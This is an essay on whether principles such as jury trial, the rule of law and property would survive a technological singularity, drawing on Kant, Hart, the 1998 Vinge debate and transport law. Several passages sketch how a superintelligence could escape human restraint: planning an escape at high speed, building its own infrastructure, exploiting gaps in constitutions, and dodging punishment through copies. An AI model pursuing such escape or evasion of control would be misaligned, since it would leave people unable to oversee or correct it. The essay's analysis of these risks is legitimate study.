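# Whether political and social principles remain valid across a technological singularity

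## What it would mean for a principle to survive

A technological singularity is the creation of intelligence greater than human, followed by change far faster and deeper than any before. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving in its usual orderly way. Its use for human history seems to go back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

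Von Neumann seems to have had technology in general in mind. The statistician Irving John Good proposed the mechanism that most later writers assume. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early, meaning one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one than people can. The better machine could then do the same, and the repeated improvement would produce what Good called an "intelligence explosion", leaving human intelligence far behind. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's guess that the first such machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century, but none did. Writers today mostly say "superintelligence",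 meaning a system much more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Parts of Good's loop are already running. At the leading AI companies, AI systems write much of the code and do a growing share of the research for their successors, though people still direct the work. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) notes that the heads of major AI laboratories project superintelligence within years.

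Political thought has so far dealt only with human beings. Some of its claims about courts, markets and elections may depend on that, and others may not.

### Principles, institutions and rules

A principle is a general claim about how a society should be arranged or how it will behave, such as "no one should judge their own case". An institution is a particular arrangement that puts a principle into practice, such as a court or an election. Detailed rules are more specific still, such as how many judges sit or how old a voter must be. Someone who asks whether democracy or the rule of law would survive a singularity may have any of these levels in mind, and the answer can differ between them.

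Trial by jury shows the difference between a principle, an institution and a detailed rule. In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), reproduced by FindLaw, the US Supreme Court said that a jury protects the accused against a corrupt or overzealous prosecutor and against a compliant, biased or eccentric judge. The principle is that officials should not hold unchecked power over a person's life and liberty, and the jury is an institution that serves it. The number of jurors is a detailed rule. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Requirement Of 12-Member Jury Eased*, the Court held in 1898 that a jury for a serious crime must have twelve members. In 1970 it dropped that requirement but kept the jury, calling the number a "historical accident" and asking only whether a jury was large enough to decide fairly. The 1970 case came from Florida, where the law provided six jurors in all but capital cases,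 according to the report of the U.S. Supreme Court.

To ask whether a principle would survive, it helps to write it as a conditional:

*If conditions C hold, arrangement P works.*

The principle P works if it achieves its purpose, which for a jury is to stop officials from convicting whomever they like. C lists the supporting conditions, the facts about people or the world that must hold for P to work. The next step is to ask which of these conditions a singularity would remove. P would fail without any one of them unless a substitute did the same job, so the method also includes looking for substitutes.

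A jury relies on at least three conditions: jurors must be able to follow the evidence, they must not depend on the prosecutor or the judge, and they must judge separately enough that one error or bribe does not decide the whole panel's vote. Suppose each juror would wrongly convict a certain innocent defendant one time in ten, and a conviction requires a unanimous vote. Twelve fully independent jurors would convict once in a trillion trials, and six would convict once in a million. Real jurors hear the same evidence and talk to each other, so their record must be far worse than this, but each partly independent juror still adds some protection. If the jurors were instead twelve copies of one digital mind (a mind that runs on a computer), they would reason alike from the same evidence, and the panel would convict one time in ten, the same rate as a single copy. Twelve human jurors who all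 consulted the same AI adviser would come close to the same result.

Jurors' understanding is also at risk. If the case concerned something a superintelligence had done, the capability gap (the difference in what two parties can understand and do) might leave human jurors unable to follow the evidence. A panel of differently built minds could restore some independence, but it would not help the human jurors understand. Material abundance would hardly affect a jury. The jury as it now exists would therefore be at risk of failing two of its three conditions, but the reason for having one would remain as strong as before for as long as anyone, human or machine, could misuse the power to punish.

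### Kant's nation of devils

Immanuel Kant thought that a political order could be sound without making its members morally better. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he responds to the objection that human beings are too selfish to sustain a republic and that only angels could do it. He argues that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of founding a state, provided they have reason. Each devil wants general laws because he wants to stay alive, but would secretly like to be exempt from them. The task is to set their selfish forces against each other so that they limit the damage each would do. The devils then behave in public as if they had no evil intentions.

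Kant's design for constitutional government relies on reason, which a superintelligence would have, and not on kindness. But it also needs two things that Kant does not list as conditions. The devils must need the law for their own preservation, and their forces must be close enough in size to cancel out. A being that nobody can threaten does not need the law's protection, and the selfishness of others does not restrain it. Kant knew of this problem among humans. In an appendix he sets out the worldly politician's view that whoever holds power will not let the people prescribe laws to him, and that a continent which feels superior to another will rob or conquer it. He answers by appealing to the duty to keep politics within the limits of right, but the nation of devils was supposed to work without a sense of duty.

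### Hart's five facts

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the list of conditions explicit. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he asks whether law may have any content whatever. Hart accepts that a wicked law can still be law, but he argues that if people want to survive and five plain facts are true of them, they have reason to adopt rules that protect persons, property and promises. He calls these rules the minimum content of natural law. They are necessary only while human beings and their world keep their main characteristics, and Hart says that several of the five facts might have been otherwise.

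The list begins with human vulnerability. People are sometimes inclined to attack each other, and their bodies are easy to hurt, so without a rule against violence they would have little point in adopting any other. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) imagines people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who draw their food from the air and so no longer need rules against violence and theft. A digital mind with backups in several places would be partly protected in the same way. Wrecking one computer would not kill it, though an enemy could still alter its code, cut its power or hunt down every copy. But Hart's crab people are all safe from one another, whereas a singularity might protect only the machines. Human beings would then need the rule against killing as much as ever, and the machines would no longer have a selfish reason to accept it.

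*Laws and Morals* depends mostly on approximate equality. People differ in strength and even more in intellect, but nobody is so powerful that he can dominate the rest for long without help. "Even the strongest must sleep at times", Hart writes, and so everyone benefits from compromise. A superintelligence would not sleep, and copying itself would reduce its need for help. A human tyrant depends on soldiers and clerks who may refuse, while a mind that can run ten thousand copies of itself can have them do the work. When equality fails, Hart argues, lawbreakers may be stronger than the people who support the law, so sanctions stop working, and the weak submit to the strong on the best terms they can make. He expected several strong men, each with his dependants, to live in an uneasy peace. His real-world example was international relations, where great differences in strength had for centuries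 kept law out of matters that states considered vital. Such an arrangement still provides some order, and the fear of defeat gives even strong parties some reason for restraint towards each other. It offers much less to the weak, and nothing to the creatures too weak to resist whom David Hume had imagined two centuries earlier.

Hart's third fact is limited altruism. Angels would not need rules against harming others, and devils who destroyed regardless of the harm to themselves could not keep any. Human beings fall between, which makes the rules both necessary and possible. Kant's devils differ from Hart's because they want above all to survive and can therefore make a bargain. Artificial minds could fall anywhere on this range, because their makers would have some influence over what they care about. If the makers built something close to an angel, they would have less need of law. But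 a mind that can be copied could resemble Hart's devil without any malice. If it cares about its goal and not about which copy lives to see it, the threat of destroying one copy as punishment may not deter that copy at all.

Hart bases property on limited resources. Food and shelter are scarce and take work to produce, so someone has to be able to keep others off the field until harvest. Scarcity also forces people to divide their labour, and then they need exchange and binding promises. Hart imagines these needs disappearing under limitless abundance, but a superintelligent economy could make goods cheap without making resources limitless. Land, energy and computing hardware would remain finite even if food cost nothing. Digital minds could also multiply as fast as someone built computers to run them, which would reduce each mind's share of these resources. Property therefore looks safer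 than one might expect, but promises are less secure, because an agent that can do everything for itself has little reason to trade.

The last fact is that people have limited understanding and strength of will, which explains why rules need enforcement. Most people can see that mutual restraint benefits them, but some give way to a quick gain. Anyone who obeyed without protection from them would be a fool, so sanctions exist to assure those willing to obey that they will be protected. A superintelligence would see its long-term interest clearly and might never be tempted by a short-term one, but that helps only if keeping the rules really does serve its long-term interest. Among rough equals it usually does. An agent that can tell when nobody will catch it, or when nobody could punish it anyway, would more often see that breaking the rules serves it better. The benefit of better understanding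 thus depends on approximate equality, which a superintelligence threatens more directly than it does the other four facts.

Copying also upsets a condition that is not among the five. In the 1958 article, Hart remarks that social, moral and legal life all depend on bodies changing slowly enough for people to recognise each other as the same individuals over long periods, a fact so familiar that nobody mentions it. He adds that this might one day be different. Promises and punishments both need a lasting individual to apply to. If a digital mind signs a contract and then copies itself five times, it is unclear who owes the debt. If one copy commits a crime, a court that locks up that copy leaves others at large with the same character and most of the same memories.

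Even where every condition holds, a principle may survive for only part of the population. *Laws and Morals* states that a viable society must extend mutual restraint to some of its members, but not necessarily to all. Slave-owning societies had law, and the masters could be scrupulous towards one another. The size of the group that masters can hold down depends on their means of coercion and on how far that group is able to organise. A set of superintelligent systems of similar strength, or the few people who controlled them, could meet Hart's conditions among themselves and live under something recognisable as the rule of law, with most of humanity outside it.

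### Three answers

Some writers hold that the main political principles would remain valid. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for the far future. They find that most of the assumptions behind the standard arguments for each would survive advanced AI, space settlement and a transformed economy. They still expect institutions to need updating, perhaps radically, because otherwise anyone who could cheaply produce AI voters could buy elections.

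Others hold that a principle survives only where the conditions it depends on also survive. Rost argues that theories of government have tacitly assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and the people they govern have roughly similar mental abilities. Courts and central banks know more than the public, but only to a limited degree. Rost argues that under a superintelligent authority, some of the usual requirements fail in ways that better institutional design cannot fix.

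The remaining answer is the unpredictability thesis, the claim that nobody can forecast society after a singularity even in outline. Vinge called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded". Goldstein and Salib could settle their differences with Rost, at least in principle, by going through the conditions one at a time. If the thesis is true, that work is pointless, because nobody can know before a singularity which conditions will hold after it.

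## The 1998 debate on whether anything can be forecast

The unpredictability thesis is influential mostly because of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who first encountered the problem in his fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, reproduces his account of trying to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails whenever a writer imagines minds greater than human, and in 1993 he applied that conclusion to history.

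### Vinge's argument

Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's case for a complete break with the past starts from speed. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation on real bodies over many generations. People can imagine the results of their actions, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Computers could run such simulations even faster, and the minds running them could build better minds in even less time. He concluded that the coming era would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

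Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs very fast. Such a mind could be dangerous. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers, for example, could spend what felt to him like ten years planning an escape in about five minutes of their time. But a patient person could in principle follow its reasoning, so speed alone would not make the future unknowable. Vinge used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from a human one in quality. To illustrate the distinction, he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

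Vinge thought science fiction writers had noticed the consequence first. They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" within decades. He inferred that people would have to discard their old models, and that the change would overturn all the human rules, perhaps very suddenly.

This conclusion does not follow from the comparison with animals. Human life differs enormously from animal life, yet people and animals still share hunger, disease and competition for territory. Vinge himself made forecasts about the era he called unknowable. He expected large minds to use human-level ones as components, he thought human extinction possible, and he quoted Good's rule about how to treat one's inferiors, which would be useless if nothing carried over. He did give one specific reason to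 expect human rules to fail. If minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink at will, there might be no lasting self for ideas of good and evil to apply to. Hart had noticed that law also depends on lasting individuals. But Vinge's reason concerns a particular condition, so people can examine it without first settling whether the whole future is unknowable.

### Goldfish and insects

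The economist Robin Hanson, who later wrote a book forecasting an economy of copied minds, thought that thousands of conversations about the singularity had produced very little criticism of it. To get more, he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Most of the contributors were scientists, programmers or science fiction writers, and they had more to offer on minds and physics than on government.

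Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans, the superhuman minds that would succeed us, with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that the comparison puts all creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none can understand another much higher on it. Goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot form abstract ideas at all, whereas we can. Hanson thought general language had been the decisive step, since a mind that has it can express an enormous range of claims. Even some very stupid computers can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail, and groups understand things that none of their members do. He expected our view of the future to fade into many possibilities, as it always has, and saw no sign of a point beyond which we could foresee nothing.

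In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, although his intuition still favoured the strong claim. Hanson had shown that the goldfish is a poor comparison, but his argument concerns what people could understand if they had enough time and an honest explanation. Vinge noted that such understanding might come slowly. A delay would matter in politics, because jurors must follow the evidence before they give a verdict and voters must judge a government before the next election. An explanation that took forty years to absorb would not help them, and they could not safely accept an explanation from the system whose conduct they were judging.

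In the email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney took up a similar comparison, in which posthumans stand to us as we stand to insects. He pointed out that insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand people proves little. But evolution has given them a working model of the world, and the fair test is whether it is as reliable for people as for everything else. Often it is, since butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice and cockroaches have long lived off humans. Finney concluded that people could likewise expect to predict some simple things about posthumans while missing most of what went on in their minds.

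Insects also show how little such predictions might help. A butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals does not protect it when a farmer ploughs up the meadow. The human decisions that affect butterflies most concern land use and pesticides, and a butterfly has no concept of either. Finney's argument refutes the claim that we could predict nothing, but it does not show that we could predict what we most need to know, such as whether posthumans would keep their agreements with us.

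### Predicting the outcome but not the moves

A better argument for the thesis, which does not rely on animals, appears in a 2007 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the thirteen commentators and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. He separated a core claim, that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind, from a strong claim, that they would make it absolutely unpredictable. The strong claim rests on an example from chess. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

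Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this reasoning into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but by definition no person is. At most, the proof rules out predicting all of the decisions. A chess beginner can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being able to play as well as the grandmaster. Yampolskiy accepts that people could do better than chance, and that they might predict an overall result without knowing the steps towards it.

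Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) discusses how someone can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky could guess Kasparov's next move no better than that of a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G", because for either player he could only look for the best move himself. Yet he was confident that Kasparov would beat Mr. G, and this belief had content because a draw or a loss would have counted against it. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving through a strange city may have no idea which way the friend will turn at each junction and still be sure of reaching the airport.

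Arbital separates the two kinds of prediction with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. An observer of Deep Blue estimates how likely each legal move is in each position, and RandomBlue chooses its moves at random according to those estimates. The observer then has the same expectations about the next move from either program, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while the same move from Deep Blue probably means that the program has found something better than the observer could see.

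This depends on knowing what the player wants. A passenger who doesn't know the driver's destination cannot predict where the car will end up, however skilled the driver is. The passenger must also know that the driver is competent and that nobody equally capable is trying to stop the journey. Kasparov would predictably beat the weaker Mr. G, but nobody could predict the winner of a match between two players of Kasparov's strength. A society of several superintelligent systems with conflicting goals might therefore be harder to forecast than a world with only one, even if everyone knew each system's goals.

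Some predictions need less knowledge of goals. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could tell that its builders were moving energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Many different goals require the same means, so people could reasonably expect a superintelligence to seek energy and materials whatever its goals. This suggests competition over resources, but it does not show how the winner would treat everyone else.

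People who write constitutions cannot predict what a particular president will do a century later, so they rely on general facts about officials, such as that most want to stay in office and out of prison. A superintelligent official would make this harder. Its goals might be unknown, and if it wanted something the constitution was meant to prevent, it might find a way to get it that nobody had thought to forbid.

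### What might carry over

In his 1998 comment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already separated unpredictability from the rest of Vinge's thesis. He argued that progress could become extremely rapid, and superintelligence could arrive, without the future becoming unknowable. He also stressed that the unpredictability claim is a strong one, because it means nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, however hard they try. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity rather than a bad one, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did now.

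That consequence is unwelcome, but the thesis could still be true, since the future might be beyond our control. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* partly avoids the consequence by arguing that people can expect profound changes, and treat them as urgent, without knowing what the changes will be. This might give them a reason to delay a singularity, but not to prefer one constitution to another. Vinge did not accept the consequence either. In 1993 he compared the singularity to an avalanche, which people can set off in better or worse ways, though he admitted that the right way may not be clear.

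Bostrom also made his own forecasts. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several independent agents competed, economic reasoning should make some of their behaviour predictable. Since people would create the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, and it would then reshape the world to fit those values. Forecasting the result would mostly mean finding out what its makers valued. Politically, competition would allow something like a market, whereas under a single superintelligence everything would depend on its makers' values, or on a mistake they made. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing agents.

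Michael Nielsen, a physicist, asked what "unpredictable" means. In his view, people can make a useful prediction whenever they have grounds for thinking some futures more probable than others. For example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 presidential election, but the evidence made it very likely. Physics and computer science already rule out some futures. Signals faster than light are almost certainly impossible, quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states, and computer scientists have proved that no computer, even a quantum one, can efficiently solve the Succinct Circuit Value problem. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, because such forecasts are difficult enough within existing society.

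The speed of light limits what a civilisation can reach in a given time. This supports the assumption that resources will stay finite, on which Hart based his argument for property, though nobody could work out from that limit whether courts will survive.

In Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, a blog post from more than a decade later, he applied the same idea of prediction to the singularity itself. Let A be the arrival of machines with human-level intelligence within a hundred years, B their rapid improvement of themselves far beyond that level, and C a transformation that leaves the world unrecognisable. Since C requires B and B requires A,

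*P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).*

Nielsen thought a moderate person might put each of the first two factors between 0.2 and 0.8 and the third between 0.3 and 0.8, which gives a probability between about 1 and 50 percent. A reader objected that the answer depends on how many steps one chooses to list. Splitting the last step in two and giving each half a similarly cautious range would lower the total without any change in the facts. Nielsen replied that the extra step makes no difference to a consistent set of probabilities. His arithmetic was right, but people who estimate each step separately are seldom consistent. Assessing a political principle condition by condition has the same problem. Five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance of surviving, have only a 33 percent chance of all surviving, and a more finely divided list would make any principle seem unlikely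 to survive.

Only one commentator, the novelist David Brin, explicitly named a condition for political institutions. He wrote that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people's ability to hold one another to account, which requires open flows of information. If he is right, secrecy would threaten all four. A large capability gap could do similar damage even without secrecy, because people cannot hold anyone to account with information they cannot interpret.

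The Australian writer Damien Broderick expected less to survive. He wrote that perhaps none of the lessons of history would offer guidance except the rules of game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and the laws of physics. He wondered why anyone would steal goods that a machine could make on demand. Broderick (2012) still described what lies beyond a singularity as opaque, with no pattern anyone could map.

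Yet his exception for game theory would also cover a good deal of political thought. Kant's argument that even intelligent devils could agree to live under laws and Hart's argument that people of roughly equal power need rules both rest on self-interest, so both could remain valid if game theory did.

Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the singularity, doubted even this in 1998. The theorems of game theory would stay true, but he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one distinct agent. Without all three, there might be no need for politics. Limited resources seem the most likely of the three to persist, for the physical reasons Nielsen gave. The number of agents is much less certain. Bostrom thought there might be only one, and Vinge imagined minds that merge and divide so freely that they would be difficult to count. If many separate minds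 remained, their goals would very likely conflict, but a single mind would have no other agent to conflict with.

### Vinge's retreat and the question of speed

In response to these criticisms, Vinge reduced his thesis to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He also found it fairly easy to imagine a superhuman whose conscious part might be no deeper than a human being, but which would draw on an enormous amount of unconscious work, much as people rely on intuition. He wrote that if the change came slowly, speculating about such minds would be a matter of life and death, which makes sense only if the speculation has some chance of being right.

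Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, an email of 7 September, found little to object to in the new wording. Nine days later, Vinge repeated his two points on the list and added that they did not restrict what the posthuman world would be like. Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle". He had hoped to focus the discussion on a specific thesis, but Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson complained that Vinge still had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen but was unwilling to defend them.

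If the weaker claim is right and the future is merely harder to understand than past futures were, it is still possible to check the conditions of a principle one at a time. The answers will be less certain, so each calls for caution. Some conditions may have no answer, but the others can still be studied.

The remaining dispute was about speed. Hanson thought most people would accept that our descendants might be unimaginable to us in a billion years, but Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson read Vinge as believing that faster processors bring faster progress. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might not matter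 until their share of the world's thinking passes some threshold. Hanson's evidence cannot rule this out, because it comes from a period when people did nearly all of the research.

The philosopher Max More thought that the physical world would slow a superintelligence down even if it arrived suddenly. To change anything, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More therefore expected a "surge" and saw no reason for the old rules to disappear overnight, or even within years. But he made an exception for the case where advanced robots and molecular manufacturing came first.

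Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a similar view with today's systems in mind. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. They criticise people who ignore such bottlenecks, among whom they count many heads of AI companies. They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there, and they go on to ask how to make drug testing faster.

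Like More, Kapoor and colleagues think that slow organisations limit the pace of change. More relied on this slowness to keep change gradual. Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability, but they also want serious reforms that would remove some of the delays. If those reforms succeeded, institutions would slow change less. Kapoor and colleagues also leave open how far AI can automate AI research, the process that Good expected to cause an intelligence explosion. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

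Vinge and Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, disagreed about how long superhumans would need the rest of humanity. Benford thought that however far ahead a small group went, it would still need everyone else to command physical power. Vinge replied that superhumans would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those they left behind. If Vinge was right, people could no longer restrain a superintelligence by refusing to work for it, as they can a human tyrant, even if the change had taken a century.

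## Transport law from the horse to the self-driving car

Transport has already become much faster and more powerful once. Within a long lifetime, people went from travelling by horse and steam train to driving cars and flying in aeroplanes, and lawmakers and judges had to decide which of the old rules to keep. Their decisions show how rules fail when the technology they govern becomes faster and more powerful, though not what a singularity would do, because human intelligence did not change.

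### Rules written for one machine

Parliament passed the Locomotive Act 1865 to control steam traction engines, which were heavy, smoky and hard to stop. The Act limited them to four miles an hour on the open road and two in towns. It also required each engine to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk sixty yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag requirement in England and cut the distance to twenty yards, but someone still had to walk in front and help with frightened horses.

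The walker was useful because a horse that bolted could kill its rider, and the engine's driver could do little about it. But the rule worked only if the machine was no faster than a pedestrian. It would have held a motor car to walking pace whatever the official speed limit was.

In 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles from these rules. Commercial Motor's *The Law of Heavy Motorcars* quotes the conditions, which required a vehicle to weigh under three tons unladen, pull no more than one other vehicle and give off no visible smoke or vapour except momentarily or by accident. The Act's text, in vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, allowed such a vehicle to travel at up to fourteen miles an hour, or at a lower limit set by regulation, and required it to carry a lamp at night and a bell or similar device to warn people of its approach. The new rules served most of the purpose of the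 old ones by other means. The bell did part of the walker's job, and the conditions on weight and smoke dealt with damage to roads and frightened horses.

MPs knew they were guessing at the right speed limit. In the Commons debate of 30 July 1896 (Hansard), Sir John Dorington proposed ten miles an hour. Henry Chaplin replied that the subject was new, that more experience might help, and that some vehicles could safely go faster than others. The House had just agreed to let the Local Government Board, a government department, set lower limits by regulation, without a new Act. Parliament raised the limit to twenty miles an hour in 1903, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history.

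Much of the older law needed no adjustment. Hansard's *Local Government Board Regulations* records the Solicitor General's explanation that a light locomotive would count as a carriage, so the existing law on the use of carriages would apply to it. The walking-pace limits also survived for the heavy locomotives they were meant for. *The Law of Locomotives*, an early twentieth-century legal column in Commercial Motor, still warned employers that these must not exceed four miles an hour, or two in a town.

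### Seeing, stopping and passing

British drivers learn that they should be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. The advice would have made sense to a coachman, and it applies at any speed. What it requires of a driver depends on the speed *v*, the reaction time *t* and the braking deceleration *a*:

*stopping distance = vt + v²/2a*

With a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a vehicle at 15 km/h (4.2 metres per second) travels 4.2 metres before the driver brakes and 1.7 metres afterwards, about 6 metres in all. At 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second), the two distances are 30.6 and 93.4 metres, about 124 metres in all. The speed is about 7 times higher but the stopping distance is about 21 times longer, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A coachman could keep to a speed that let him stop within the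 distance he could see without thinking about it. To follow the same principle, a motorway driver needs long sight lines, good headlights and a large gap to the car in front, and engineers have to design the road to provide the view.

The formula also shows how much a quicker mind would help. Suppose a driver can see 60 metres ahead on a dark road. With a one-second reaction time, the highest speed that satisfies the principle is 72 km/h. A machine that reacts in a tenth of a second could drive at 86 km/h. Reacting even faster would gain almost nothing, because the tyres still need distance to stop the car. Even a superintelligence would have to slow down for a blind bend, unless it had another way to know what was round the corner.

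Keeping to one side of the road has lasted for a different reason. Two drivers who meet head-on can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and neither gains by switching sides alone. The choice of side hardly matters. Sweden changed from left to right overnight in September 1967, and the convention worked as well as before. It needs little policing, since a driver who ignores it is likely to crash. It requires only that vehicles share a road, that a collision would hurt both parties, and that each can expect the other to know the convention. Minds of very different ability could meet those conditions. The driver of a tank has less to fear from a small car, and an agent that could not be hurt would similarly have less reason to comply.

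When two ships differ in manoeuvrability, the rules usually place the duty to keep clear on the one that can more easily avoid a collision. Under the international collision regulations of 1972, a vessel under power must generally keep out of the way of a vessel under sail, because its crew can turn or slow down when they choose, while a sailing boat depends on the wind. The sailing vessel must normally hold its course and speed so that the other crew can predict where it will be, but it must act if the other crew alone can no longer prevent a collision.

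A power-driven vessel normally keeps clear of a sailing vessel, but in a narrow channel a sailing vessel must not impede a ship that can navigate safely only within the channel. A large tanker there may be unable to turn without running aground, while a small yacht can often sail in the shallows beside the channel. Both rules favour the less manoeuvrable vessel. Another exception is that an overtaking vessel must keep clear, whether it is under sail or power.

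The rules that require a tanker to give way to a yacht are the nearest thing in transport to a rule between a superintelligence and a human being. If the duty to avoid harm falls on whoever is better able to avoid it, the more capable party's duties would grow as the gap in capability widened. But the tanker's captain gives way because officials can revoke the captain's licence, courts can award damages against the owners, and most captains do not want to drown anyone, not because the yacht could retaliate. The yacht's safety therefore depends on institutions stronger than the tanker, or on the captain's decency.

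### Old law, new objects

For centuries, English lawyers repeated the maxim that whoever owns land owns everything above it, up to the heavens. Nobody needed to know whether this was true until aeroplanes crossed other people's land. The US Supreme Court answered the question in *United States v. Causby* (1946, text on Justia). The Causbys kept chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport in North Carolina. During the war, military aircraft approaching one runway flew over the property at 83 feet, which was 67 feet above the house. About 150 chickens died after flying into the walls in fright, and the family had to give up the chicken business.

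The government argued that the flights were within airspace that Congress had opened to the public, and that the owners did not own air they had never occupied. Justice William Douglas agreed that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", because otherwise every flight across the continent would expose the airline to countless claims for trespass. But he found that the family had still lost something. Landowners own at least as much of the space above the ground as they can occupy or use in connection with the land, because without control of the air just above it they could not put up a building, plant a tree or even run a fence. Flights take property when they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with that use, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes. The Court sent the case back because the lower court, which had awarded $2,000,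 had not described exactly what right of flight the government had acquired or for how long.

The doctrine had combined two claims that nobody had needed to separate. Owners need control of their surroundings to use their land, and this remained true after the aeroplane was invented. The doctrine also held that their control extends upward without limit, which had been harmless only because nobody could fly. Other legal principles may contain similar claims that are harmless only because of what people cannot yet do.

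Thirty years earlier, a New York court had met a similar problem with cars. Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Cardozo considered whether a manufacturer owed a duty of care to anyone except its immediate purchaser. Courts usually said no, but they had recognized an exception since *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), in which a seller who mislabeled a poison and sold it to a druggist had to compensate the customer who eventually took it.

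Buick wanted to limit the exception to poisons, explosives and weapons, things whose purpose is to injure or destroy. Cardozo pointed out that the court had already applied it to a painter's scaffold and a restaurant's coffee urn. He applied it to anything that was reasonably certain to endanger life if made carelessly, provided the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again. A car designed to go fifty miles an hour met both conditions. The dealer was almost the only person who could be expected not to ride in it, yet on Buick's argument he was the only one the company had to protect. Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel, because the things that posed an imminent danger had changed even though the principle requiring such danger had not.

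Whether the principle stayed the same is less clear. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, who dissented, thought the decision went further than any earlier one in the state. In his view, a seller was generally liable only to the immediate buyer, and the poison case was one of a few exceptions. He noted that the car had been going only eight miles an hour, and that the wheel's supplier had sold Buick 80,000 wheels with no known case of defective wood. Later lawyers have tended to agree with him about how much the decision changed, but not about the result. A textbook quoted in *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), an article on the case, credits Cardozo with substantially abolishing the old rule. British judges also took up the reasoning. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, Lord Macmillan cited *MacPherson* as a development of the principle in the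 poison case.

Cardozo and Bartlett were describing the same change at different levels of generality. The principle that makers must take care where they can foresee danger to others survived the car, but the rule that a seller answers only to the buyer did not. Anyone who asks which principles would outlast a singularity therefore risks choosing ones so vague that they survive anything but decide very little. Cardozo's principle avoids this because a jury can check its conditions. It could fail if a product changed so much after its sale that its maker could no longer foresee the danger.

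### The law of the horse

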